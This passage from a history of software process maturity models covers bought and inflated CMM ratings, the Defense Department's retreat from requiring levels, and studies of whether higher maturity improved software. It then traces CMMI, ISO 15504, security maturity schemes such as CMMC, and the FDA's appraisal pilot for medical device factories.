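The first problem was the sale of ratings. A lead appraiser, using a pseudonym, recalled a meeting about ten years earlier at which an executive asked, "How much for a Level 2?" She left, but her colleague stayed and the company got its rating. Another appraiser said that some Chinese consultancies had promised clients a level and then expected him to award it. An assessment cost about $100,000, and the company being assessed chose the lead appraiser, who could be one of its own employees. The rest of the team, usually three to seven people, came from inside the company. An anonymous appraiser described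 these team members' position as a conflict, because they had to be objective while their employer wanted a particular level.

Companies probably exaggerated their ratings more often than they bought them. Assessors usually examined 10 to 30 per cent of a company's projects, but every services company that Koch interviewed presented the result as covering the whole firm. An SEI official insisted that nobody claimed a rating for an entire organization, but Koch quickly found four companies, Cognizant, Patni, Satyam and Zensar, advertising "enterprise CMM 5" without saying where the assessments had taken place or how many projects they had covered.

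The companies argued that everyone had to follow the same central process, so a sample of projects could represent the whole company. This assumes that staff did follow the process, which is what the assessment is supposed to find out. In Jung and Goldenson's data, the typical assessment covered four projects. If ten of a company's 40 projects ignore the official process, a random sample of four will miss all ten about 30 per cent of the time, and a sample the company helped to choose will miss them more often.

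Ratings also never expired. Some Indian firms were adding 50 or 60 developers a week, and a firm could keep advertising a level it had earned when it was much smaller. Customers rarely checked. The head of one Indian provider that claimed level 5 said that fewer than 10 per cent of customers asked for proof. Ron Radice, whose team at IBM had published the five-stage framework of 1985, worked with a Chicago company whose supplier claimed level 4 but had never been assessed.

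Koch's evidence comes mostly from interviews, some of them anonymous, and cannot show how often appraisers cheated. The SEI could not say either. It acknowledged that it had recently revoked one appraiser's licence over an improper level 4 rating, but it did not monitor companies' claims and would not reveal which companies appraisers had assessed. Humphrey was not surprised by the cheating. He told Koch that when there is a simple number and "lots of money is involved, someone's going to cheat". He saw no point in turning the SEI into a regulator, because buyers would still have to do their own research. But they could hardly do that properly without access to the appraisal records.

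### The Defense Department steps back

The Department of Defense, whose contracts had made level 3 valuable, was also losing confidence in it. The department discussed the problem with industry at a workshop in September 2005. Two months later Schaeffer, the official responsible for systems engineering, summarized the findings in *DoD and CMMI* (2005). The workshop found that programs ran at lower levels than their organizations advertised, that appraisals used small samples, and that companies did not consistently apply the more advanced practices after winning a contract. Schaeffer added that some organizations stopped improving once they had the level a customer required, and that others let their standards slip.

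By the spring of 2006 the department's guidance encouraged process improvement but no longer mentioned a level. One reason was that many suppliers had already reached level 3, so asking for it did little to tell them apart. Another was that companies had pursued the rating instead of the improvement the department originally wanted.

Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues (2007), in *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite*, complain that many programs still asked bidders for a maturity level although no Defense Department policy required one. They call the department's lack of emphasis on ratings "prudent" because some suppliers did not perform as their ratings implied. Data collected by the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors' work, confirmed the mismatch. They don't report how large it was, so it is hard to know whether a level 3 supplier was usually a little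 worse than its rating or occasionally much worse.

The department and its industry partners then had the rules changed in version 1.2 of CMMI. Ratings now expired after three years. Appraisers had to disclose which projects they had examined and what percentage of the total these made up, and the SEI had to review a result before the company could advertise it. Defence contractors that wanted credit for a recent appraisal had to post the disclosure where government buyers could read it. Schaeffer and colleagues also advised buyers to look at the profile of separate process areas rather than the single level, much as Humphrey had wanted in 1987. According to *CMMI Update for Acquirers* (2007), a set of departmental slides, buyers could check after awarding a contract that their own project was following the promised processes.

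These changes addressed most of Koch's complaints about stale and inflated claims but did less to make appraisals independent. Lead appraisers could no longer rate their own employers, but the rule did not cover the rest of the team, and companies still sponsored their own appraisals.

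## Whether higher levels meant better software, 1994 to 2012

Even an accurate rating is of little use to a buyer if companies at higher levels write no better software than the rest. For several years, hardly anyone had figures on this. When the SEI surveyed people in charge of process improvement in 1993, they ranked numbers on what the improvement achieved as their greatest need.

The SEI responded with a study of early adopters. For *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement* (1994), Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues approached 20 organizations and obtained data from 13, including Motorola, Hewlett-Packard and Texas Instruments. The other seven dropped out for reasons such as being unable to release their data or having measurements with little connection to the CMM. Since the organizations counted defects and lines of code differently, the team compared each one only with its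 own past. It expressed the change as a compound yearly rate, so tripling productivity in three years counts as a gain of 44 per cent a year.

At the median, productivity rose by 35 per cent a year, defect reports after release fell by 39 per cent a year, and each dollar spent on improvement returned five dollars. One organization kept up the 39 per cent annual fall for nine years, a total reduction of about 99 per cent.

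These medians come from very few cases. Only four organizations supplied productivity figures, and their yearly gains were 9, 12, 58 and 67 per cent, so none was close to the median of 35. The 67 per cent gain came mainly from comparing two similar projects, only one of which had adopted the improvements. Many of the same people worked on both, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The 58 per cent gain counted code reused from earlier programs, and without that code it was 28 per cent. Five organizations supplied figures on defect reports, and the two largest falls, of 70 and 94 per cent a year, were each measured over a year and a half or less. One probably reflected a major release at the start of the period, followed by much less new code.

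Herbsleb and colleagues acknowledged the larger problem that all 13 organizations had had good experiences and supplied data from successful divisions and projects. They offered the results as a sign of what was possible in a supportive environment, and that seems the right way to read them.

El Emam and Goldenson explain why this kind of evidence leans towards success. Companies whose improvement programmes fail rarely publish the results, and companies at low levels rarely have results to publish because they don't keep records. Of 300 software measurement programmes companies started since 1980, fewer than 75 were considered successful in 1990. The lack of records can also bias findings against the CMM. A statistical study that needs good data will leave out the least mature companies, and covering a narrower range of levels makes a real difference between them harder to detect.

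Opinion surveys don't require performance records. In one survey that El Emam and Goldenson review, people from assessed organizations rated their employer's performance. Those from organizations at higher levels more often chose "good" or "excellent" for meeting schedules, product quality, productivity, customer satisfaction and morale, but the result for meeting budgets was not statistically significant. Many respondents probably knew their employer's level, and some had presumably worked hard to reach it, so their ratings may have been biased.

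### Motorola's 34 projects

Motorola's Government Electronics Division, which had about 350 software engineers, published what became one of the best-known results. Diaz and Sligo (1997), in *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola*, sorted 34 projects by maturity level and compared them:

| Level | Projects | Productivity (level 2 = 1) | Speed (older project = 1) | Defects per million lines |
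|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Not available | 1.0 | Not available |
| 2 | 9 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 890 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 411 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 205 |
| 5 | 9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 126 |

The lines are assembly-equivalent lines, which estimate how long each program would be in a basic machine-level language. A defect here is a problem that nobody catches in the phase of work where it was introduced, such as a design mistake found only in testing. Each project's speed is measured against that of a similar project the division completed before 1992.

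The defect rate fell sevenfold between levels 2 and 5, but several things besides maturity could have contributed. Motorola was also running its Six Sigma quality programme and a drive to develop products ten times faster, and Diaz and Sligo acknowledge that these account for part of the improvement. Some projects could use automatic code generation, which did not exist when others began. The projects also assessed their own maturity every quarter. Staff scored each activity from 1 to 10, and a project reached a level if it averaged at least 7 in every process area up to that level.

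The most awkward problem is that most of the projects were unfinished. Diaz and Sligo adjusted for this by counting lines only in proportion to the work done. But design mistakes are hard to detect before testing begins, so a project in its early phases will tend to show fewer defects than one near its end. From 1994 the division also tried to start all new projects at level 5. If the level 5 projects were therefore younger on average, part of their advantage would disappear as they progressed.

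Their estimate of the financial return is weaker still. They assume that each defect takes 16 hours to fix at $100 an hour, so cutting defects from 445 to 63 on a project of 500,000 assembly-equivalent lines saves $611,200. The project's share of the division's spending on improvement is $90,180, which gives a return of 677 per cent. But the saving reflects the whole move from level 2 to level 5, while the cost is only one project's share of current spending, even though the division had been working on its processes since 1989.

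Speed and productivity both dipped at level 3, which Diaz and Sligo blame on introducing too many new procedures at once. They conclude that level 3 is the least beneficial goal an organization could set. Two years later, the Defense Department made it the minimum goal for contractors on its largest programs. Only five projects were at level 3, though, so the dip could easily be due to chance.

### Budgets on Air Force contracts

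The CMM's makers promised first of all that results would come closer to their targets, but few researchers tested this directly. The US Air Force had suitable data because its contractors had to report costs and schedules in a standard form. Two students at the Air Force Institute of Technology collected these reports in 1994, and El Emam and Goldenson later reanalysed the 25 projects with the most relevant ratings: three at level 1, eleven at level 2 and eleven at level 3.

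The contractors reported a cost index, which is the budgeted cost of the work done so far divided by its actual cost. The original analysis used the index as it stood, which makes spending less than planned look like a success. One level 2 project had an index of 2.05, meaning that the work had cost less than half its budget. This is pleasant for the customer but a bad forecast. El Emam and Goldenson therefore measured the distance from the target in either direction:

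deviation = |budgeted cost of the work done − actual cost| / actual cost

In the listed project data, the median deviation is 76 per cent at level 1, 22 per cent at level 2 and 5 per cent at level 3. A trend this strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001). The median schedule deviations are 45, 5 and 5 per cent, a much weaker trend (p = 0.098).

Only three of the 25 projects were at level 1, and the projects were not fully independent, because some came from the same contract or were the same project after a second assessment. A contractor can also meet its budget by asking for a larger one. Even so, this is some of the better evidence for the model, because it comes from the cost reports of a range of contractors and tests what the CMM's makers had promised.

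Other tests gave weaker support. El Emam and Goldenson describe a study of 15 projects in one organization in which the results all pointed in the expected direction but gave no strong evidence. In the SPICE trials, higher capability was associated with better project performance mainly in organizations with more than 50 IT staff. The evidence for smaller organizations was weak, although results from studies using other measures conflict on whether size matters.

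### What quality cost

Reviews, documents and measurements take time, so a mature process might produce better software more slowly and at greater expense. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) tested this in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, using 30 software products from one large IT firm. For a given level of quality, higher maturity went with more effort. But higher maturity also went with higher quality, which saved time and effort, presumably because staff had fewer mistakes to correct. The savings exceeded the extra work, so the more mature projects took less effort overall and finished sooner.

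A 1 per cent rise in maturity was associated with a 1.589 per cent rise in quality. If the same relationship held for the 50 per cent rise from level 2 to level 3, quality would increase by a factor of 1.5^1.589, or about 1.9. This calculation treats maturity levels as ordinary quantities, which is questionable because an organization at level 4 is not twice as mature as one at level 2 in any clear sense.

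*Process Maturity and Software Quality* (Harter and Slaughter, 2000) analyzes 33 products that the systems integration division of an IT company developed over 12 years. Harter and Slaughter measured quality during development, when the customer tested the product, and once it was in use. Higher maturity went with higher quality at each point, and quality at one point carried over to the next. But the evidence for a direct effect of maturity was weaker at each successive point. The one-tailed p-value was below 0.001 in development, 0.002 at customer testing and 0.036 once customers were using the product, and in a simpler version of the model the last figure was 0.058.

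The benefit may also shrink at higher maturity levels. El Emam and Goldenson cite two studies, one of defects and one of effort, in which each further process improvement helped less than the one before. They caution that some flattening is inevitable because the number of defects cannot fall below zero.

### Projects at level 5

*Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, published by Agrawal and Chari in 2007, covers 37 projects, nearly all of them business applications, from four large outsourcing companies, all at level 5, the top level. Agrawal and Chari tested whether characteristics such as complexity, staff ability, schedule pressure and changes to the requirements predicted a project's effort, its duration and the number of defects that customers found in the first three months.

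Only program size mattered. A program 1 per cent larger took 0.61 per cent more effort and 0.27 per cent more time, and had 0.3 per cent more defects. Agrawal and Chari infer that a highly mature process largely removes the variation that other factors would cause. A model based only on size predicted effort and time with an average error of about 12 per cent, and defects with an error of about 49 per cent. They contrast these figures with errors of 100 per cent or more for well-known estimating models.

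The CMM's designers expected reduced variation, but this study gives only weak support for it. The study has no projects at lower levels, so it cannot show that staff ability or changing requirements would have mattered more there. These factors also seem to have varied too little in the sample to explain much. Customers made only seven changes to the requirements on average, and 21 of the 37 projects were under no schedule pressure.

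The 12 per cent error also seems too low. The published equation implies that a typical project had about 86,000 lines of code, yet the average was about 360,000, so sizes must have varied enormously. Size left around a third of the variation in effort unexplained, so predictions for such different projects should often have been wrong by much more than 12 per cent. Agrawal and Chari may have calculated the errors on the logarithms that their model uses. On that scale, a typical project that took twice the predicted effort would show an error of only about 10 per cent.

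### Sixty-one projects from different companies

Few studies compared actual defect counts across companies. One that did, *The Impact of Process Maturity on Defect Density* (Shah, Morisio and Torchiano, 2012), used 61 projects from the files of Capers Jones, a consultant who had collected software data for decades. Shah's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Characterization of Software Quality* (2014), gives the full figures. The 32 projects from companies with a CMMI appraisal averaged 12.5 defects per thousand lines of code, and the 29 from companies without one averaged 13.5. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.745).

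Nine of the 32 projects behind this apparently poor result for CMMI came from companies appraised at level 1, so separating the levels gives a clearer picture. The average was 13.9 defects at level 1, 12.1 at level 3 and 11.7 at level 5. Only the difference between levels 1 and 3 was significant; the difference between levels 3 and 5 was not. Shah and colleagues conclude that process affects quality less than one might expect, and the 13 per cent fall between levels 1 and 3 is indeed very small compared with Motorola's figures.

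The small number is also questionable. The thesis defines defect density by the defects people found, while the published abstract refers to delivered defects. The two differ greatly because a company with thorough reviews finds more of its mistakes before delivery. Elsewhere Jones put delivered defects at 0.75 per thousand lines for level 1 and 0.05 for level 5, so the 61-project figures probably include many defects that the companies fixed before release. If so, they could hide a large improvement in the software customers received.

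The spread is also odd, because the CMM's designers expected results to vary less at higher levels. The nine level 1 projects had a standard deviation of only 0.25 defects per thousand lines, compared with 2.2 at level 3. Some of the figures may be estimates. El Emam and Goldenson report that when a company did not count its defects, Jones's earlier firm generally extrapolated from similar companies that did.

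Shah then tested a separate set of 93 NASA projects. Average defect density was 49.9 at low maturity, 43.2 at medium and 36.3 at high. Again, only the step from low to medium was statistically significant.

### Whether maturity caused the gains

Nobody assigned maturity levels to companies at random, so other explanations for their results are always possible. El Emam and Goldenson concluded in 1999 that none of the studies they had reviewed established causation. A company might have improved anyway. It might have hired better people, and one study they cite found that the lead designer's ability was related to the quality of a project's requirements. Or it might have bought better tools, which in another study raised productivity and reduced failures after release.

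Studies of a single firm hold its management and customers roughly constant, but maturity usually rises over time, along with many other things that affect software. Comparisons across firms are less affected by changes over time, but the firms differ in money, staff and type of work. Because the two kinds of study have such different weaknesses, agreement between them is stronger evidence than another result of either kind.

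The studies agree much more about the lower levels than about the top. Air Force contractors at level 3 kept much closer to their budgets than those at level 1, and Jones's level 3 projects had somewhat fewer defects. Motorola's defect rate fell by more than two thirds between levels 3 and 5, but the 61 projects show no significant change. A buyer therefore had a reasonable case for preferring a genuine level 3 supplier to a level 1 supplier, but a much weaker case for paying extra for level 5.

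The agreement among the single-firm studies is also weaker evidence than it seems. Donald Harter and Sandra Slaughter worked on both of the studies from 2000 and on a larger one from 2012. All three describe the firm so similarly that they probably draw, at least partly, on the same division's records.

### Whether the severe defects fell too

Most of these studies count a misspelled label and a system crash as one defect each. A company could halve its defects by fixing misspellings and leave its customers no safer. Hewlett-Packard's experience suggested that total defects can fall faster than serious ones. The company aimed to cut its defects after release tenfold in five years, and its critical and serious defects by the same factor. After nine years, defects per line of code had fallen sixfold, but critical and serious defects only 2.5-fold.

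If both figures refer to the same quantity of code, a company that began with 600 defects, 100 of them severe, would have ended with 100 defects, 40 of them severe, and the severe share would have risen from 17 to 40 per cent. But the second figure may be a total rather than a rate. If so, and if the company was writing much more code by the end, severe defects per line could have fallen almost as fast as the rest.

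In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (2012), Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter cite this as anecdotal evidence and then provide the most detailed study of the question. They examined 7,545 defects in an inventory management system of 7.7 million lines, which one company developed for a major customer over about 20 years. Developers or the customer's testers found 6,190 of the defects before the customer accepted the software, and users found the other 1,355 afterwards.

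Over those years the company climbed from level 1 to level 5, and outside teams did all the appraisals. The developer and the customer both reviewed whether each defect was critical, serious, minor or cosmetic. This was a useful check because the contract obliged the developer to fix severe defects quickly. Harter and colleagues count critical and serious defects as severe, and these make up about 60 per cent of the total.

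They then asked how likely a detected defect was to be severe, given the maturity level and the type of project. Since the outcome is yes or no, a straight-line formula will not do, because it can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. They used a probit model, which first adds up the influences on a defect and then converts the sum into a probability:

P(severe) = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × level + b₂ × size + b₃ × complexity + b₄ × ambiguity + interactions)

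Ambiguity is a rating from 1 to 5 of how unclear the customer's requirements were. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. It is 0.5 when the sum is zero, and approaches 0 or 1 as the sum becomes very negative or very positive. Each variable is measured as a difference from its average, so for an average defect found in development the sum is b₀, or 0.275, and Φ(0.275) is 0.61. The coefficient for maturity is −0.069, so a maturity one level above average gives a sum of 0.206 and a probability of 0.58.

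The interactions let the effect of maturity differ between projects. For a project half a standard deviation more complex than average, each extra level lowers the sum by about 0.13 instead of 0.07. For one that is simpler by the same amount, it lowers the sum by less than 0.01. The model's predictions for the severe share of detected defects are:

| Type of project | Development, level 1 | Development, level 5 | In use, level 1 | In use, level 5 |
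|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 65.84% | 45.38% | 82.99% | 17.39% |
| Simple | 61.33% | 60.19% | 76.69% | 36.87% |
| Large | 68.85% | 44.26% | 81.24% | 20.03% |
| Small | 58.10% | 61.27% | 78.69% | 33.23% |
| Clear requirements | 64.00% | 46.62% | 77.84% | 23.63% |
| Ambiguous requirements | 63.21% | 58.98% | 82.01% | 28.92% |

During development, maturity helped with complex and large projects but made almost no difference to simple ones. This makes sense if a disciplined process mainly helps coordinate work that nobody can keep in their head. Maturity also helped much less when the requirements were ambiguous. Reviews and tests can check that a program matches its specification, but they are less useful when the specification leaves unclear what the program should do. Among defects that users found, the share that were severe fell steeply as maturity rose for every type of project, and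 ambiguity made no significant difference.

The result for development is fragile. Maturity and severity had an unadjusted correlation of −0.009, which is practically zero. The company's later, more mature projects were also more complex, and the effect of maturity appears only after adjusting for this. Even then, the one-tailed p-value is 0.032, so the effect would not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level in a two-tailed test. The result for defects in use is much stronger, with an unadjusted correlation of −0.15 and a p-value below 0.001.

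Both results depend on fewer than 7,545 independent cases, because defects in the same project shared a team and a maturity level. Projects averaged about 50 severe development defects each, so the development defects came from only about 70 projects.

The model also has no separate term for time. The company was mostly at low levels early on and at level 5 in the final years, so anything else that improved over two decades could be mistaken for an effect of maturity. The company's slip from level 3 to level 2 in the thirteenth year, and its recovery in the fourteenth, help a little to separate the effect of maturity from that of time. Harter and colleagues report that over the whole period the severe share moved in the opposite direction to the level. They also checked team experience, staff turnover and team size, and found that none had a significant effect on severity.

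A falling share of severe defects does not by itself mean that there were fewer of them. Suppose a level 1 project finds 100 defects, 66 of them severe. If better reviews on a later, similar project find 45 more minor defects but prevent none of the severe ones, the severe share falls to about 45 per cent, almost exactly the fall that the model predicts for complex work. Harter and colleagues answer that earlier studies had found fewer defects overall at higher levels. Taken together, these findings suggest that severe defects probably did become less common. But one of those earlier studies, by Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, probably used the same firm's records.

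The study also covers only detected defects and has no data on accidents or the harm they caused. Its severe group combines defects that crash a program with defects that make it work incorrectly, and the worst kind may be a small part of the group. In a separate sample that Harter and colleagues cite from Jones, only 3 per cent of defects were in the top severity category and 47 per cent in the second. In the payroll company's log, an error that left 20,000 hospital staff unpaid and a wrong total in a monthly report would each count as one severe defect.

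## CMMI and the spread to security and safety, 2000 to 2025

The SEI was replacing the CMM while researchers were still testing whether it worked. The CMM's popularity had led to similar models, including one for managing staff and one for systems engineering, which deals with a whole product, such as a radar, rather than only its software. A radar manufacturer might therefore need two or three models that divided up much the same work differently. According to Druffel, the Department of Defense asked the SEI to merge the best practices for software development, systems engineering and acquisition into one framework. The SEI released a first version of CMMI in 2000 and a comprehensive version, with training and an appraisal method, in 2002.

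### Maturity levels and capability levels

CMMI kept the five maturity levels and the gating rule, together known as the staged representation. It also added a continuous representation, in which an organization chooses the process areas to improve and receives a capability level for each. These levels originally ran from 0 to 5, but the SEI dropped the top two in 2010. At level 0, the organization does not do all the basic work of the process. At level 1 it does that work, at level 2 it also plans and monitors the work, and at level 3 it follows a process adapted from an organization-wide standard.

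The contractor with uncontrolled code changes would still be at maturity level 1 under CMMI, but in the continuous representation it could have capability level 3 in every other area and level 0 in configuration management. The two representations contain the same practices. Maturity level 2 requires capability level 2 in every area assigned to that level, and maturity level 3 requires capability level 3 in every area assigned to levels 2 and 3.

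The SEI merged its appraisal methods too. Druffel reports that assessments for improvement and evaluations for contracts had sometimes given inconsistent results, so in 1995 the SEI set common requirements for both. CMMI then introduced a single method, SCAMPI, with three classes. Class A requires the most evidence and is the only one that produces a rating. Classes B and C are cheaper and suit an organization that mainly wants to know its weaknesses.

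| Version | Year | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2002 | First comprehensive framework, with both representations |
| 1.2 | 2006 | Tighter appraisal rules; separate models for acquisition and services follow |
| 1.3 | 2010 | Capability levels stop at 3; new guidance for agile methods |
| 2.0 | 2018 | One model replaces the separate ones, with more emphasis on measured performance |
| 3.0 | 2023 | Three new domains, making eight |

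The acquisition model owed much to General Motors, which approached the SEI in 2005 to get better at buying software. ISACA lists eight domains in version 3.0: Development, Services, Supplier Management, Security, Safety, Data Management, People Management and Virtual Work. An organization picks the domains that fit its business, so two companies at the same level may have demonstrated quite different capabilities.

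By then the SEI no longer ran CMMI. Carnegie Mellon created the CMMI Institute in 2012 to run it, and ISACA, a professional association best known for certifying IT auditors, bought the Institute in 2016. The Institute has since extended the maturity model to AI. In *CDRH’s Case for Quality and CMMI* (2022), Lear and Kaplan, who both work for ISACA, count 4,075 appraisals in 2021 alone. They also report that appraised organizations fully met 81 per cent of their performance objectives between 2019 and 2021. But the organizations set those objectives themselves, and Lear and Kaplan do not compare them with companies that did not use CMMI, so the figure is little help in deciding whether CMMI works.

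### The international standard

The SPICE project set out to bring together other countries' and companies' own assessment methods. Its trials supplied the best evidence on agreement between assessors. El Emam and Goldenson (1998) note in *SPICE* that software engineering standards often rested on opinion and anecdote. They thought the evidence should ideally come before the standard, but saw trials during the drafting as a considerable improvement on earlier practice. The project resulted in ISO/IEC 15504, which appeared as a technical report in 1998 and as a full standard from 2003. The ISO/IEC 33000 series began to replace it in 2015.

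The standard rates each process separately, on capability levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 has one process attribute, meaning a feature that the process should have, and each higher level has two. Assessors judge how fully the process achieves each attribute and convert the percentage into one of four ratings:

| Rating | Achievement |
|---|---|
| Not achieved | 0 to 15% |
| Partially achieved | More than 15%, up to 50% |
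| Largely achieved | More than 50%, up to 85% |
| Fully achieved | More than 85% |

A process reaches a level if it at least largely achieves the attributes of that level and fully achieves those of every level below. Assessors might rate the payroll team's handling of bugs like this:

| Level | Attribute | What assessors look for | Achievement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process performance | Programmers fix the reported bugs | 95% | Fully |
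| 2 | Performance management | The manager plans and tracks the repairs | 90% | Fully |
| 2 | Work product management | Someone checks and controls the records and changed files | 70% | Largely |
| 3 | Process definition | The company has a standard procedure for bugs | 60% | Largely |
| 3 | Process deployment | Trained staff follow that procedure | 40% | Partially |

The team is at level 2. It misses level 3 because it only partially achieves process deployment and does not fully achieve work product management. Largely achieving work product management was enough for level 2, but level 3 requires full achievement. Unlike a simple pass or fail, the rule allows some shortfall at the level an organization has just reached, but none at the levels below it.

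The percentages look more exact than they are. Suppose the team improves until 88 per cent of its records are in order, which deserves a "fully", and assessors rate it from a random sample of 20. There is a 44 per cent chance that 17 or fewer of the sampled records (at most 85 per cent) will be in order. The assessors would then rate the attribute "largely", and the team would stay at level 2 whatever it had done about deployment.

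### Security: from private scores to a condition of contract

A company that has had no serious breach may be well protected or merely lucky. Maturity models suit security in this respect, because they give managers something to assess besides the company's record of breaches.

The US Department of Energy published its Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2) in 2012, originally for electricity companies. Version 2.1, from 2022, has more than 350 practices in ten domains, such as controlling access and responding to incidents. Each domain gets its own level from 0 to 3, and there is no overall level. To reach a level in a domain, a company must at least largely implement every practice up to that level. Staff usually score their own company in a workshop, and they don't have to show anyone the result. The department advises companies to set a target for each domain based on their risks,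 because the top level everywhere may not be worth the cost.

OWASP, a non-profit community of security specialists, publishes the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) for teams that write software. SAMM covers 15 practices, such as threat assessment and security testing, with two questions at each of three levels. Each answer is worth 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the score for a practice is the sum of the averages at the three levels. A team with full marks at level 1, answers worth 0.5 and 0.25 at level 2, and nothing at level 3 scores 1.375 out of 3. This gives credit for partial progress, but there is no gating rule that requires a team to complete one level before earning credit for the next. A team that did nothing at level 1 and everything at levels 2 and 3 would score 2, the same as a team that had completed levels 1 and 2.

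Both models are voluntary, and a company that overrates itself mostly harms its own planning. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is different. From the end of 2017, defence contractors holding sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements, and the department largely relied on their own assurances that they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not meeting the requirements consistently. The department then built CMMC with help from the SEI and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, and released it in January 2020.

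The original CMMC had five levels and rated both a contractor's security practices and how well established they were. In November 2021 the department cut the levels to three and removed the ratings of process maturity altogether. In spite of its name, CMMC is now mainly a checklist of security requirements:

- **Level 1** has 15 basic requirements, which contractors check themselves every year.
- **Level 2** has the 110 requirements. Depending on the contract, either the contractor or an accredited outside assessor checks them every three years.
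- **Level 3** adds 24 requirements, which government assessors check.

At level 2 a contractor starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it fails, depending on the requirement's importance. With at least 88 points it can obtain a conditional status, but generally only if each failed requirement is worth one point, and it must close the gaps within 180 days.

A bidder without the CMMC status a contract specifies cannot receive the award, whereas the 1999 policy on the CMM let a bidder below level 3 win with a plan to improve. A senior official at the contractor must also confirm every year that the company still complies, and a false statement can lead to prosecution or a civil claim for fraud. Contractors still choose and pay their outside assessors, although an assessor may not certify a company it has helped to prepare. The department began putting the requirement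 into contracts in November 2025 and is phasing it in over three years, so it will take a while to find out whether certified contractors suffer fewer breaches.

### A safety regulator tries CMMI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the closest example of a safety regulator relying on a maturity appraisal. It inspects the factories that make medical devices, and by 2011 it believed manufacturers were concentrating on passing inspections instead of improving their products. It worked on the problem with the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a public-private partnership. In a 2015 study, the consortium and the consultancy Deloitte compared maturity models from several industries and recommended CMMI.

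The choice drew complaints immediately, according to the FDA's *Case for Quality Voluntary Manufacturing and Product Quality Pilot Program Results*. The agency heard much the same warnings when it consulted the Department of Defense and companies that had used CMMI. They said that requiring a level for a benefit had created a new form of compliance, with practices that existed only to meet the requirement. When managers imposed the model as a checklist, the resulting behaviour did not reflect how people really worked. Rigorous appraisals had also led organizations to spend their effort on producing evidence for the appraisers.

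The FDA designed its pilot, which began in January 2018, to avoid these problems. Factories did not have to reach any level, and their staff did not see the questions beforehand. The appraisers spent most of their time talking to the people who did the work. Each appraisal took about five days and covered 11 of the 25 practice areas then available for development. To join, a factory needed a good inspection record.

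In return, the FDA stopped routine inspections of participating factories and waived some of the inspections it normally makes before approving a high-risk device. It also promised faster reviews. Manufacturers of these devices have to give 30 days' notice of many manufacturing changes, and the FDA aimed to answer in five business days. It aimed to cut the review for moving production to another site from 180 days to ten business days. It kept the right to inspect if it saw signs of danger. During the first year it waived 40 routine and four pre-approval inspections, as Mulero reported in *CDRH’s Case for Quality Pilot Gains Momentum* (2018).

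The pilot left out CMMI's practice area for managing risk. The FDA argued that its regulations already required participants to manage risk, and that it reviewed their risk assessments when it approved their products. This avoided duplication, but the appraisals did not directly examine how well a manufacturer identified hazards. The pilot also excluded design, suppliers and servicing, so a factory could do very well in an appraisal even if the device it made was badly designed.

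### What the pilot found

By June 2019 the pilot had 46 active factories from 23 companies. The FDA mostly reviewed manufacturing changes as quickly as promised. It answered 66 per cent of 98 notices within its target, and the average for all 98 was seven business days. The three requests to move production took 95, 23 and 13 days.

Participants also had weak scores in the appraisal areas concerned with continuous improvement, a problem that inspections had apparently missed. All of them had the system that regulations require for correcting and preventing problems, but the FDA concluded that manufacturers had built these systems more to demonstrate compliance than to solve problems. This finding is probably the best argument for the programme, since the inspections themselves may have encouraged that behaviour.

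The evidence that products became safer is much weaker. The FDA reports that 882 high-risk patients received treatment because of the pilot, but this resulted from approving changes 21 days sooner, which the agency could have done without any appraisal. Participants also reported fewer defects and large savings. One factory's governance score rose from 31 to 61 per cent within a year. However, participants could drop most practice areas and add others before their second appraisal, so overall progress is hard to judge.

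The FDA did inspect five times during the pilot, twice because of a scheduling mistake and three times because of possible safety problems, and found no violations. That is reassuring, but five is a small sample. Even if 30 per cent of the factories had violations, inspections of five randomly chosen factories would find none about one time in six.

Most of the remaining evidence is opinion. In the pilot, 85 per cent of 236 respondents said the appraisal directly helped product quality. Craven (2025), in *MedCon*, reports a 2024 survey in which 95 per cent of 362 respondents said the appraisal had identified ways to improve quality. Their companies had volunteered and, as the FDA's *Voluntary Improvement Program* (2023) notes of the pilot, paid for their own appraisals. Neither the pilot report nor the surveys compare recalls or injuries at participating factories with those at similar factories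 outside the programme.

The programme became permanent in 2021. The National Center for Health Research, a non-profit, criticised the FDA's draft policy for the programme in *NCHR Comments on Fostering Medical Device Improvement* (2022). It objected that appraisers who want to stay in business must please the companies they appraise. It also expected the manufacturers most in need of improvement not to take part, and complained that the draft had no penalties for supplying inaccurate information.

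The final policy, the FDA's *Fostering Medical Device Improvement* (2023), partly meets these objections. ISACA certifies the appraisers and has procedures to prevent conflicts of interest, and the FDA can suspend or remove a manufacturer that supplies false information. But a manufacturer that is removed loses only the benefits of a voluntary programme, and manufacturers still pay for their appraisals. At the conference Craven covered, a manager at Fisher & Paykel Healthcare praised her company's long relationship with its lead appraiser, whom it had kept for six years. An appraiser who knows a company that well may notice deeper problems, but may also find it harder to deliver bad news.

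The FDA now says only that it may consider appraisal results when deciding whom to inspect, whereas it had earlier promised to forgo routine inspections. It receives a summary score for each practice area, by company and location, but the programme issues no rating or certificate that a manufacturer could advertise. The review targets are also longer, at 10 calendar days for quality improvements and 25 for moving production.

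The FDA's drug centre has been developing a separate assessment for pharmaceutical factories. *Lessons from CDER's Quality Management Maturity Pilot Programs* (Maguire, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) describes its early trials, which similarly aimed to look beyond minimum manufacturing standards. In February 2026 the FDA was still recruiting volunteers to test it, partly to make sure that different assessments would give consistent results (FDA, 2026).

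## Process maturity in agile and exploratory work, from 1994

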